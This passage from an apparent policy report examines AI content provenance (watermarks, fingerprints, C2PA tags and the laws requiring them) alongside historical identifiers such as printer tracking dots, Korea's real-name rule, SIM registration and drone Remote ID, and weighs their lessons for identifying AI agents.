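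Researchers have improved on this simple method. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered 32-bit messages from 200 tokens 89.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method. With 16-bit messages, it still succeeded 86.0% of the time after an attacker replaced 10% of the text. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90.01% accuracy for 32 bits in 300 tokens after paraphrasing.

Such percentages can mean different things. If 90% of the individual bits are right and errors are independent, the chance that all 32 are right is only about 3%. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) argue in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* that the usual measures offer little practical insight, and propose a confidence score for each bit. An investigator could then see which parts of an account number to doubt.

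Image watermarks make small pixel changes that a detector can recognise. They generally survive a screenshot and some cropping, but not determined attempts to remove them. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues removed one robust watermark 93% to 99% of the time by adding noise to the image and having an AI model redraw it.

Attackers can forge watermarks too. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues spent under $50 learning enough about several text watermarks to imitate or remove them more than 80% of the time. A fraudster who forges a watermark that includes an account number could frame the account's owner.

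### How many accounts can a watermark distinguish?

A message of *b* bits can take 2^*b* values, which limits how many accounts it can tell apart.

| Bits | Possible values | What they could distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | AI systems |
| 16 | 65,536 | Customers of a small company |
| 32 | About 4.3 billion | Every account at a service with a billion users |
| 64 | About 18 billion billion | Every reply the service ever writes |

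A service with a billion accounts needs at least 30 bits to give each account its own value. With 16 bits, about 15,000 accounts would share each value, although a timestamp and the company's logs could still distinguish them.

Account numbers also need to be long enough that most possible numbers are unassigned, or a reading error can point to an innocent person. If a billion accounts use 32-bit numbers, about 23% of possible numbers are assigned. Suppose the decoder gets the number wrong 10.2% of the time, as in Park and colleagues' test, and the wrong numbers are random. About 2.4% of texts, or one in 42, would then be traced to the wrong account. With 64-bit numbers, an error would almost never match an account, but the text would have to be longer for the decoder to read the number as reliably.

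*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) warns against treating a watermark as the only evidence in a serious case and recommends anonymising or encrypting any message in the watermark that is linked to a user. Encryption would stop strangers from reading an account number in the watermark, but the AI company could still use the number to track its customers.

### Fingerprints

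To fingerprint its output, an AI company calculates a short summary of each image or text it generates and saves it in a database, leaving the file unchanged. Similar content has similar summaries. The company may also save the user's account with the summary. When someone submits a suspect image, the company searches the database for a close match. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could trace videos back to its Sora generator by searching for similar images and sound.

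Fingerprints can survive a lot of editing. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues tested a similar method for text with a database of 15 million AI outputs. The method detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. It is close to searching a provider's logs, and it raises the same question of how long the provider should keep them.

The tolerance that lets a fingerprint still match an edited image also produces false matches. Suppose an image's fingerprint has 64 bits and the software accepts up to 10 differences. If the bits were random, two unrelated images would match about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search of a billion images would return about 10 false matches.

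| Method | Where the information is | Who can read it | What usually defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file | Anyone | A screenshot, or a website that deletes it |
| Watermark | In the content | Whoever has the key or detector | Heavy rewriting, or redrawing by another AI |
| Fingerprint | In a database | Whoever runs the database | Large changes to the content |

If someone removes the manifest from a file, C2PA allows a watermark or fingerprint to link the file to a copy of the manifest in an online repository. That would help the hotel if the reviewer had posted a screenshot. But a person who deletes the location from her own photo may not know that a repository still has it.

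### The dots on printed pages

Many colour laser printers add a faint pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimetre wide, to every page. In 2005, EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that researchers had decoded the pattern from one line of Xerox printers and found that it contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains that the dots form a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeats across the page. Each column stands for a number, so the serial number 00654321 becomes 00, 65, 43 and 21. The top row and the left column help detect reading errors.

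The dots don't contain a name, but a sales record can connect the printer's serial number to a buyer. EFF cites a 2004 report that Dutch police were using the dots, with manufacturers' help, to investigate a large railway-ticket forgery. But the buyer may not have printed the page. Several of EFF's samples, for example, came from copy shops.

The US Secret Service had worked with printer manufacturers on the tracking dots since at least the early 1990s, without public debate. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code, but EFF's staff and volunteers decoded it by comparing test pages. A Xerox researcher told EFF that the company identified printers only when they were linked to suspected counterfeit money. That may have been true, but no law limited the company to those cases.

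EFF later obtained government documents suggesting that all the major manufacturers had secretly agreed to make their printers traceable. EFF could not confirm this, but in 2017 it thought it likely that all recent colour laser printers marked their pages somehow. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) reports that a study of 1,286 prints from 141 printers found previously unknown patterns. The researchers released a tool for anonymising printouts about 14 years after the dots became public knowledge.

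Ordinary logs were enough to identify Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor who leaked a classified report in 2017, though people often credit her arrest to the printer's tracking dots. According to the FBI agent's affidavit, *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), an audit showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner's desk computer showed email contact with the news outlet that published a scan of it. The scan did contain dots, and outsiders decoded the printing date from them. The dots may have confirmed the result, but the affidavit doesn't mention them, and Garrick notes that it omits some of what he knew.

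### The number in Office files and the Melissa virus

In March 1999 The Independent reported Microsoft's admission that Windows generated a serial number that ended up hidden in documents and could help trace their authors. Microsoft defended the number in a notice to customers, which Katz forwarded to a security mailing list in *New Patches Address Privacy Concerns* (1999). Microsoft argued that the number could not reliably identify an author because it came partly from the computer's network card. Its purpose was to help other companies' tools keep track of documents, but few of those companies used it.

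The defence that the identifier was only a number was weak here too, because Microsoft could have linked the numbers to customers. Tech Monitor reported that when people registered Windows 98, their computers sent Microsoft an identifying number even if they had declined. Microsoft denied using the numbers to track documents and promised to delete the records. It also released a tool to remove the numbers from existing files and left the feature out of Office 2000.

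A week after Microsoft's notice, the Melissa virus began spreading through infected Word documents that emailed themselves to the first 50 people in a victim's address book. The programmer Richard Smith used the hidden number to connect the virus to a writer known as VicodinES. But police arrested David Smith, a network programmer in New Jersey. According to Tech Monitor, the authorities believed he had downloaded and modified VicodinES's work. If so, the number pointed to the source of the file rather than to the person who released the virus.

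The Register's *Alleged Melissa maker nicked* (1999) reported that the number was believed to have helped locate David Smith, but noted that a spokeswoman had not confirmed this. Official accounts credit the internet provider America Online (AOL). In InternetNews' *Suspected Melissa Virus Creator Caught*, a spokesperson for New Jersey's attorney general said a call from an AOL lawyer led investigators to Smith's address. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002) also credits a tip from AOL. Smith had posted the virus using a stolen AOL account and his own account with a local provider, which gave investigators its records.

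The same mistake could happen with the bedbug photo. If a pest-control company generated it for an advertisement and the reviewer copied it, a tag with an account number would lead the hotel to the company instead of the reviewer.

### What the law requires in a tag

None of the three main laws on marking AI content requires a user's name in the tag, but two require a number for each piece of content.

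| Law | In force | What the hidden tag must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market | That AI generated or manipulated the content |
| China's labelling measures | Since 1 September 2025 | That AI made the content, the service provider's name or code, and a content number |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Since 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment delayed it | The provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier |

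**European Union.** Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code with practical steps for complying. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Under drafts of the code, providers would combine signed metadata with a watermark, because either can fail alone. Neither the wording nor the purpose of Article 50 requires the mark to include an account number. An account number would be personal data under EU data protection law, so a company that added one would have to justify collecting it.

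In China, companies must put a hidden tag in the file's metadata, and many kinds of content also need a visible or audible label. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The rules also forbid maliciously deleting, altering or forging tags. Because Chinese online services generally have to verify users' real identities, a provider's logs can link a tag's content number to a named person.

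**California's law** covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text generators. Those companies must also offer a free tool for detecting their own tags. The law separates data about the system from "personal provenance data", which includes any unique device or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The tool may not reveal personal provenance data, which should stop the hotel from uploading the bedbug photo to learn who made it. But the law doesn't stop the company from linking the required identifier to an account in its own logs, and a court could order the company to check them.

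California's law will soon cover more than AI companies. From January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip tags that meet recognised standards, which should improve on the result of The Washington Post's test. From 2028, new cameras and phones will have to tag what they record with the manufacturer, model and time by default.

### Journalists, dissidents and default settings

EFF argued in 2005 that printer dots would make it easier for governments to find dissidents, who depend on anonymous leaflets. A dissident today might use AI to translate a leaflet or disguise a witness's voice. The 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used AI to replace the faces of people fleeing persecution. A tag showing that AI had altered the faces would inform viewers and put nobody at risk. If the tag also included an account number, the police would know which account's records to demand.

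Default settings matter because people forget about metadata or don't know it is there. In 2012 the magazine Vice published a photo of the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was hiding from Belizean police. The file still contained the phone's GPS reading, which showed he was in Guatemala.

C2PA's supporters reply that the standard doesn't require anyone's name. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that its core statements come from machines and that other groups have written extensions for naming people and organisations. One such extension lets a named person take responsibility for the content, and slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) describe it as optional. The specification also strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain information goes into the tag.

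As with optional agent IDs, people who leave the field empty may be at a disadvantage. If news sites treat unsigned photos as probable fakes, a photographer in a dangerous place may have to choose between giving her name and being ignored. WITNESS, a human rights group that worked on C2PA's assessment of possible harms, has argued for tags that show how people made something instead of who made it. That would also suit most viewers of AI content, who mainly want to know whether a picture is real.

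Another reply is that editors can remove sensitive details. C2PA calls this redaction and requires the new manifest to record it. If an editor deletes a GPS location, readers can see what type of information is missing but not what it contained. The editor cannot delete the list of edits, and redaction does not change copies that other people already have. She also has to find every sensitive detail herself. If she blurs a source's face but leaves a thumbnail of the original photo, the thumbnail may still show it.

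People have less control over a watermark because they usually can't read its message. An auditor could still test whether it tracks accounts. The auditor would use the same model and settings to generate 100 texts from each of two accounts, alternating between the accounts, and have the company decode the messages. If one value kept appearing for the first account and another for the second, the watermark would be identifying customers. If every text carried a new random number, the auditor would need to check whether the company's logs linked those numbers to accounts, and when the company deleted those logs.

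## Have compulsory identifiers reduced abuse?

There is little good evidence that abuse falls when governments make people or machines carry identifiers. South Korea's real-name rule for websites may have reduced swearing for a while. No strong study shows that compulsory SIM card registration cut crime, and American police had made little use of the identifiers that drones broadcast when auditors looked in 2024. The best case for compulsion is that an ID check can work at a place offenders can't easily avoid, such as a bank.

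An identifier might discourage people from causing harm (deterrence), help someone notice it (detection), or help trace it to the person responsible (attribution). Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose victims report one scam in ten, police trace one in five reported scams, and courts punish one in four traced scammers. Then 0.5% of scams lead to punishment. An ID that let police trace four in five reported scams would raise that to 2%.

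Compulsory identifiers might still deter some people by making them easier to catch. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence. But a scammer who carries no ID, or somebody else's, is no more likely to be caught than before.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, large South Korean websites had to check people's identities before letting them post. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012), most sites relied on credit agencies, which matched a user's name to details such as the resident registration number that the government gives every citizen. Users could still post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity data until six months after a post came down, so if a post was never removed, the site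 might keep the data forever. In 2009 the government lowered the size threshold for these checks to 100,000 daily users, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

Within weeks, an official said that nasty posts had "plummeted this month", while a spokeswoman for the portal Daum said that the rule had hardly worked (The Korea Times, 2007).

In the most detailed before-and-after study, *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim searched two political forums for 34 swear words. The forum on a big portal used nicknames, while the one on a newspaper's site already showed real names.

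| Forum and period | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Portal, before and after the law in 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal, same weeks of 2006, with no new law | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper, before and after the law in 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |

If the portal's figure would otherwise have risen as it did in 2006, the law cut swearing by about 2.2 percentage points, or more than a third. That is a large effect, but it comes from one forum and one comparison year. Slanderous expressions fell less, from 31.2% of posts to about 27.7%. (The paper prints 22.73%, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

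In the same data, 31.7% of the portal users who swore in the month before the law swore again in the month after it, compared with 30.2% in the same period of 2006. So these users apparently didn't reform, and the overall fall may have come from a change in who was posting.

Cho and Kim's regression suggests that occasional users swore less and heavy users swore more. But it compares each group in 2007 with all users in 2006, and someone who posts once a month has fewer chances to swear again than someone who posts daily. Cho and Kim also note that most large sites already checked identities when people signed up. If so, many users were already traceable, and the law mainly made them more aware of it.

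Other studies found smaller effects or none. Poynter (2012) relays a report that the regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Korean newspapers gave this as 0.9 percentage points, from 13.9% of messages to 13%. Caragliano, in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, describes a study in which two big portals kept deleting around 5% of posts, and others in which an early fall in violent comments did not last. The share of posts deleted is a poor measure of abuse, however, because it also depends on how strict the moderators are.

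One study even found more abuse on sites that checked identities. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compared 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign, when the rule was being phased out and some sites had stopped enforcing it. On sites that still checked identities, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on the rest.

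This doesn't show that identity checks cause abuse. Sites chose whether to keep the checks, and those with the worst commenters may have had the most reason to. Only five sites kept them, and 71 people wrote nearly half of the comments there. Commenters who logged in with a social media account, which made their profile visible to other readers, were less abusive (10.7% against 17.0%). But they chose to log in that way, and people planning to be abusive probably wouldn't.

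### What the rule cost

The effect on participation is also unclear. Monthly posts on the portal's forum fell by about 10% in the 60 days after the law, though they had risen sharply in the same weeks of 2006. Over six months they more than doubled, during a presidential election. Cho and Kim conclude that the law did not affect participation overall, but they can't rule out that it discouraged particular people, such as critics of the government, while politics drew in others.

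The court pointed out that foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no resident registration number were in effect barred from posting.

Other users moved to sites that didn't apply the rule. Google refused to apply it and switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube. According to Caragliano, users got around this by changing their country setting. A Korean portal official quoted in Asia Economy's *Political Circles Snapping at Every Opportunity* blames the rule for the decline of domestic video sites. The official had an obvious interest in blaming the rule, and YouTube also became dominant in many countries without one, but the law clearly put Korean sites at a disadvantage.

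The greatest harm came in July 2011, when hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 49 million people. AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported that the data included names, phone numbers and resident registration numbers. The company had encoded the registration numbers and passwords, according to Yoon (2011). Koreans could easily replace a stolen password, but until 2017 they could rarely change their registration number.

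Big sites had collected this data before 2007, so the law was not the only reason the company held it. But Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* (2011) argues that the rule made the breach worse, and reports that a month after the breach the government was planning to drop the rule.

Stolen numbers also weakened attribution, because anyone with another person's name and number could post as that person. The court thought police could find most ordinary offenders through internet addresses anyway. In August 2012 it unanimously struck down the rule. It found no evidence that defamatory and insulting posts had fallen significantly, and said the rule treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers.

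### SIM cards

More than 150 countries require people to show identification to use a prepaid SIM card, usually to help police trace phones used for extortion, fraud or terrorism.

*Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013), by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, found no evidence that registration reduces crime. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found no empirical evidence that it does so directly. GSMA has a reason to be sceptical, because its members have to carry out the checks. But *Missed Connections*, a law journal article, finds that the evidence governments offer is largely anecdotal, and that some case studies show the opposite effect.

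Hardly anyone has been able to test properly whether registration reduces abuse, so the lack of evidence does not show that it fails. Governments normally introduce it nationwide all at once, which leaves no region for comparison. They also tend to act after an attack or a wave of crime, when crime may fall even without a new law.

Mexico is the best-known case. It introduced mandatory SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an official assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it was aimed at (GSMA, quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*). The policy therefore failed at attribution as well as deterrence. Cerillion's *From anonymity to accountability*, a software vendor's blog post, states that extortion rose by 40% in those years. Even if that is right, it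 doesn't show that registration caused the rise, since organised crime was growing in Mexico anyway. The post's more telling detail is that criminals reportedly used up to 18 SIM cards in a single extortion scheme.

A register is only useful if the names in it are right. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns that compulsory registration can create an underground market in stolen or fraudulently registered cards. In Tanzania, ENACT (2020) found that the law did not provide for cancelling a registration as soon as the holder died, which left dead people's details open to misuse by criminals. In the Philippines, which began compulsory registration in late 2022, investigators told senators in 2023 that they had registered a card using a picture of a monkey. A police officer who traces a scam text to a falsely registered card cannot identify the sender from the registration.

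Identity checks also burden honest people. According to TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security*, GSMA estimates that about a billion people may have no formal identification. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* identifies undocumented migrants and the very poor as the people most likely to be excluded. Registers also leak personal data. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* records a hacker's claim to have 1.3 billion Indonesian registrations, including national identity numbers.

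### Drones that broadcast the pilot's location

Remote ID for drones is the closest physical counterpart to an agent that announces itself. Under rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in 2021, most drones must broadcast a radio message about once a second, which a nearby phone with the right app can pick up. It contains:

- the drone's serial number, or a temporary number for the flight
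- the drone's position, altitude and speed
- the position of the control station, and so of the pilot
- the time, and whether there is an emergency

An older drone can carry an add-on module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. Hobbyists' drones under 250 grams are exempt. The message doesn't include the owner's name. Only the FAA can match the broadcast number to its registration records and share the result with the police.

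The FAA included the pilot's location in the information drones must broadcast because the pilot isn't on board. Looking up a drone's registration might take a day, while a flight often lasts less than half an hour. If somebody is flying a drone over a crowded stadium, an officer needs to know where to find them.

Pilots objected that strangers could use the same information to find and harass them. DJI, the biggest drone maker, already had its own broadcast system, and in March 2022 Ukraine's government complained that Russian forces were using it to locate Ukrainian drone pilots. Researchers later showed that DJI had not encrypted the pilot's position, so anyone with suitable radio equipment could read it.

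Tyler Brennan, who owned a drone-racing shop, challenged the American rule in *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*, arguing that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. In July 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that people nearly always fly drones in public and so can't reasonably expect their location during a flight to be private. Brennan worried that the government might store the broadcasts and build a history of each pilot, as police have done with licence plate cameras. The court did not approve that use of the data, but said that the rule itself didn't provide for it. A pilot could bring a new case if it happened.

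The FAA put off enforcing its Remote ID rule for drones from September 2023 until March 2024, partly because add-on modules were scarce. That June, GAO reported that local police forces knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was working on a way to give police drone registration details, but had no plan or timetable for finishing it. The broadcasts were unlikely to deter abuse while so few officers could use them.

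Later that year, the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of mysterious drones over New Jersey, which produced about 100 leads. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. Remote ID can identify a drone that is broadcasting, but an object that isn't broadcasting may be a plane, a tiny exempt drone, or a smuggler's drone with its transmitter switched off.

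Compliance is hard to measure because a receiver detects only the drones that comply. An inspector needs radar or cameras to count the others. A broadcast may also be false, because the rule doesn't require a digital signature, so a cheap transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there.

In December 2024, Boston police arrested two men after a drone flew dangerously close to Logan Airport. Police credited monitoring technology that showed the operators' position during the flight, but didn't say whether it had used Remote ID. The arrests support the case for including the pilot's location in a drone's broadcasts, at least for catching careless pilots who don't hide it.

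A June 2025 executive order directed the FAA to work towards giving agencies automatic, real-time access to the personal details behind Remote ID signals. This would make attribution much faster, but it would also remove the delay during which somebody could check whether an officer had a good reason to request those details.

### The case for checking IDs at a chokepoint

The Constitutional Court of Korea treated phones differently from websites. Its *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Telecommunications Services* (2019) upheld a law that makes people prove who they are when they sign a mobile phone contract. The law aimed to stop criminals from using phones in other people's names, particularly for phone scams, and to protect the people whose names they would use. The court noted that operators delete the last six digits of the registration number after the check,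 and that the check takes place before customers have called anyone. Two judges dissented, objecting that not everyone who wants an anonymous phone intends to commit a crime and that narrower measures could prevent identity theft.

The court weighed rights and didn't measure whether the phone checks cut crime. But its two decisions suggest a practical argument for checking identity at a chokepoint, a step that abusers can't easily avoid. Someone who wants to post insults can move to another website, so a rule has to cover nearly all of them. A scammer needs an account somewhere to receive money, and a check there can work even if he was anonymous at every earlier step.

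Identity checks on people selling scrap metal provide some evidence that compulsory identifiers reduce abuse. In 2012, police and scrap dealers in north-east England began asking sellers for identification, and the scheme then spread region by region. A Home Office evaluation published in 2015 concluded that the measures against metal theft had reduced it by more than falling metal prices could explain. A ban on paying cash for scrap also began in 2012, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the ID checks. The checks may still have helped, because thieves had to sell stolen cable to a dealer wherever they stole it.

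Identity checks at a chokepoint fail if some of the firms responsible don't carry them out. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. A criminal who is turned away can keep emailing until he finds a firm that doesn't check. Criminals also pay other people to open bank accounts for them, and China's agent-identity system has the same weakness.

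### Which results carry over to agents?

The drop in swearing in Korea is probably the result least relevant to AI agents. Someone about to post an angry insult may stop if they remember that the site knows their name. Embarrassment won't stop an agent, and a person who sets one up to commit fraud has planned it in advance. An ID might make honest operators more careful, since complaints would reach them faster, but none of these systems was a test of that.

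People can evade identifiers for agents too, and more easily. A Korean user had to change a setting to reach foreign YouTube, and a Mexican extortionist had to buy 18 SIM cards. A fraudster can make a thousand copies of an agent in seconds and run them from another country. Police can walk to a drone pilot's location, but they can't reach that fraudster the same way. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a working contact at the operator who can stop it while it is still causing harm.

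Compliance by honest users could be much higher than with drones. A few large companies run many of the agents that people use, and each could add an ID to all of its agents with one software update. Higher compliance would make a missing ID a stronger sign of fraud. Suppose a bank deals with 10,000 agents, 100 of them fraudulent, and 80 of the fraudulent ones carry no ID. If 99% of the honest agents carry one, the bank sees 179 agents without an ID, and 45% of them are fraudulent. If only 70% of the honest agents carry one, it sees 3,050, and fewer than 3% are fraudulent. The bank can reasonably look into every agent without an ID in the first case, but in the second it would mostly be bothering honest customers.

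This works only if the bank can tell it is dealing with an agent, which it often can't if the agent uses a customer's password.

The chokepoint argument carries over best to AI agents, because copying an agent doesn't copy a bank account. Suppose a stand-in charges $200 to open an account. A fraudster with 1,000 agents would pay $200,000 if each needed its own account, but only $200 if they all shared one. The bank therefore has to limit what goes through each account, however many agents use it. The same applies to other things an agent may need, such as a phone number or a rented server. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies check the identities of their foreign customers, partly because of the risk that those customers would train AI models for cyberattacks.

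An identity check at the bank would not prevent harm that doesn't involve a bank, such as harassment or a break-in by an agent on a private computer. It would also shut out people without documents, who already have trouble getting accounts and phones. But people whose agents only read web pages could stay anonymous.

Governments could get better evidence about agent IDs than they did about SIM card registration by phasing in the requirement. Half of the banks in a trial, chosen at random, could require an ID for large payments by agents six months before the others. Researchers would compare fraud losses in the two groups and monitor banks outside the trial in case the fraud moved there. They would also need to count how many traces led to the person responsible, how many ended at a stand-in, and how many honest customers the ID check turned away.
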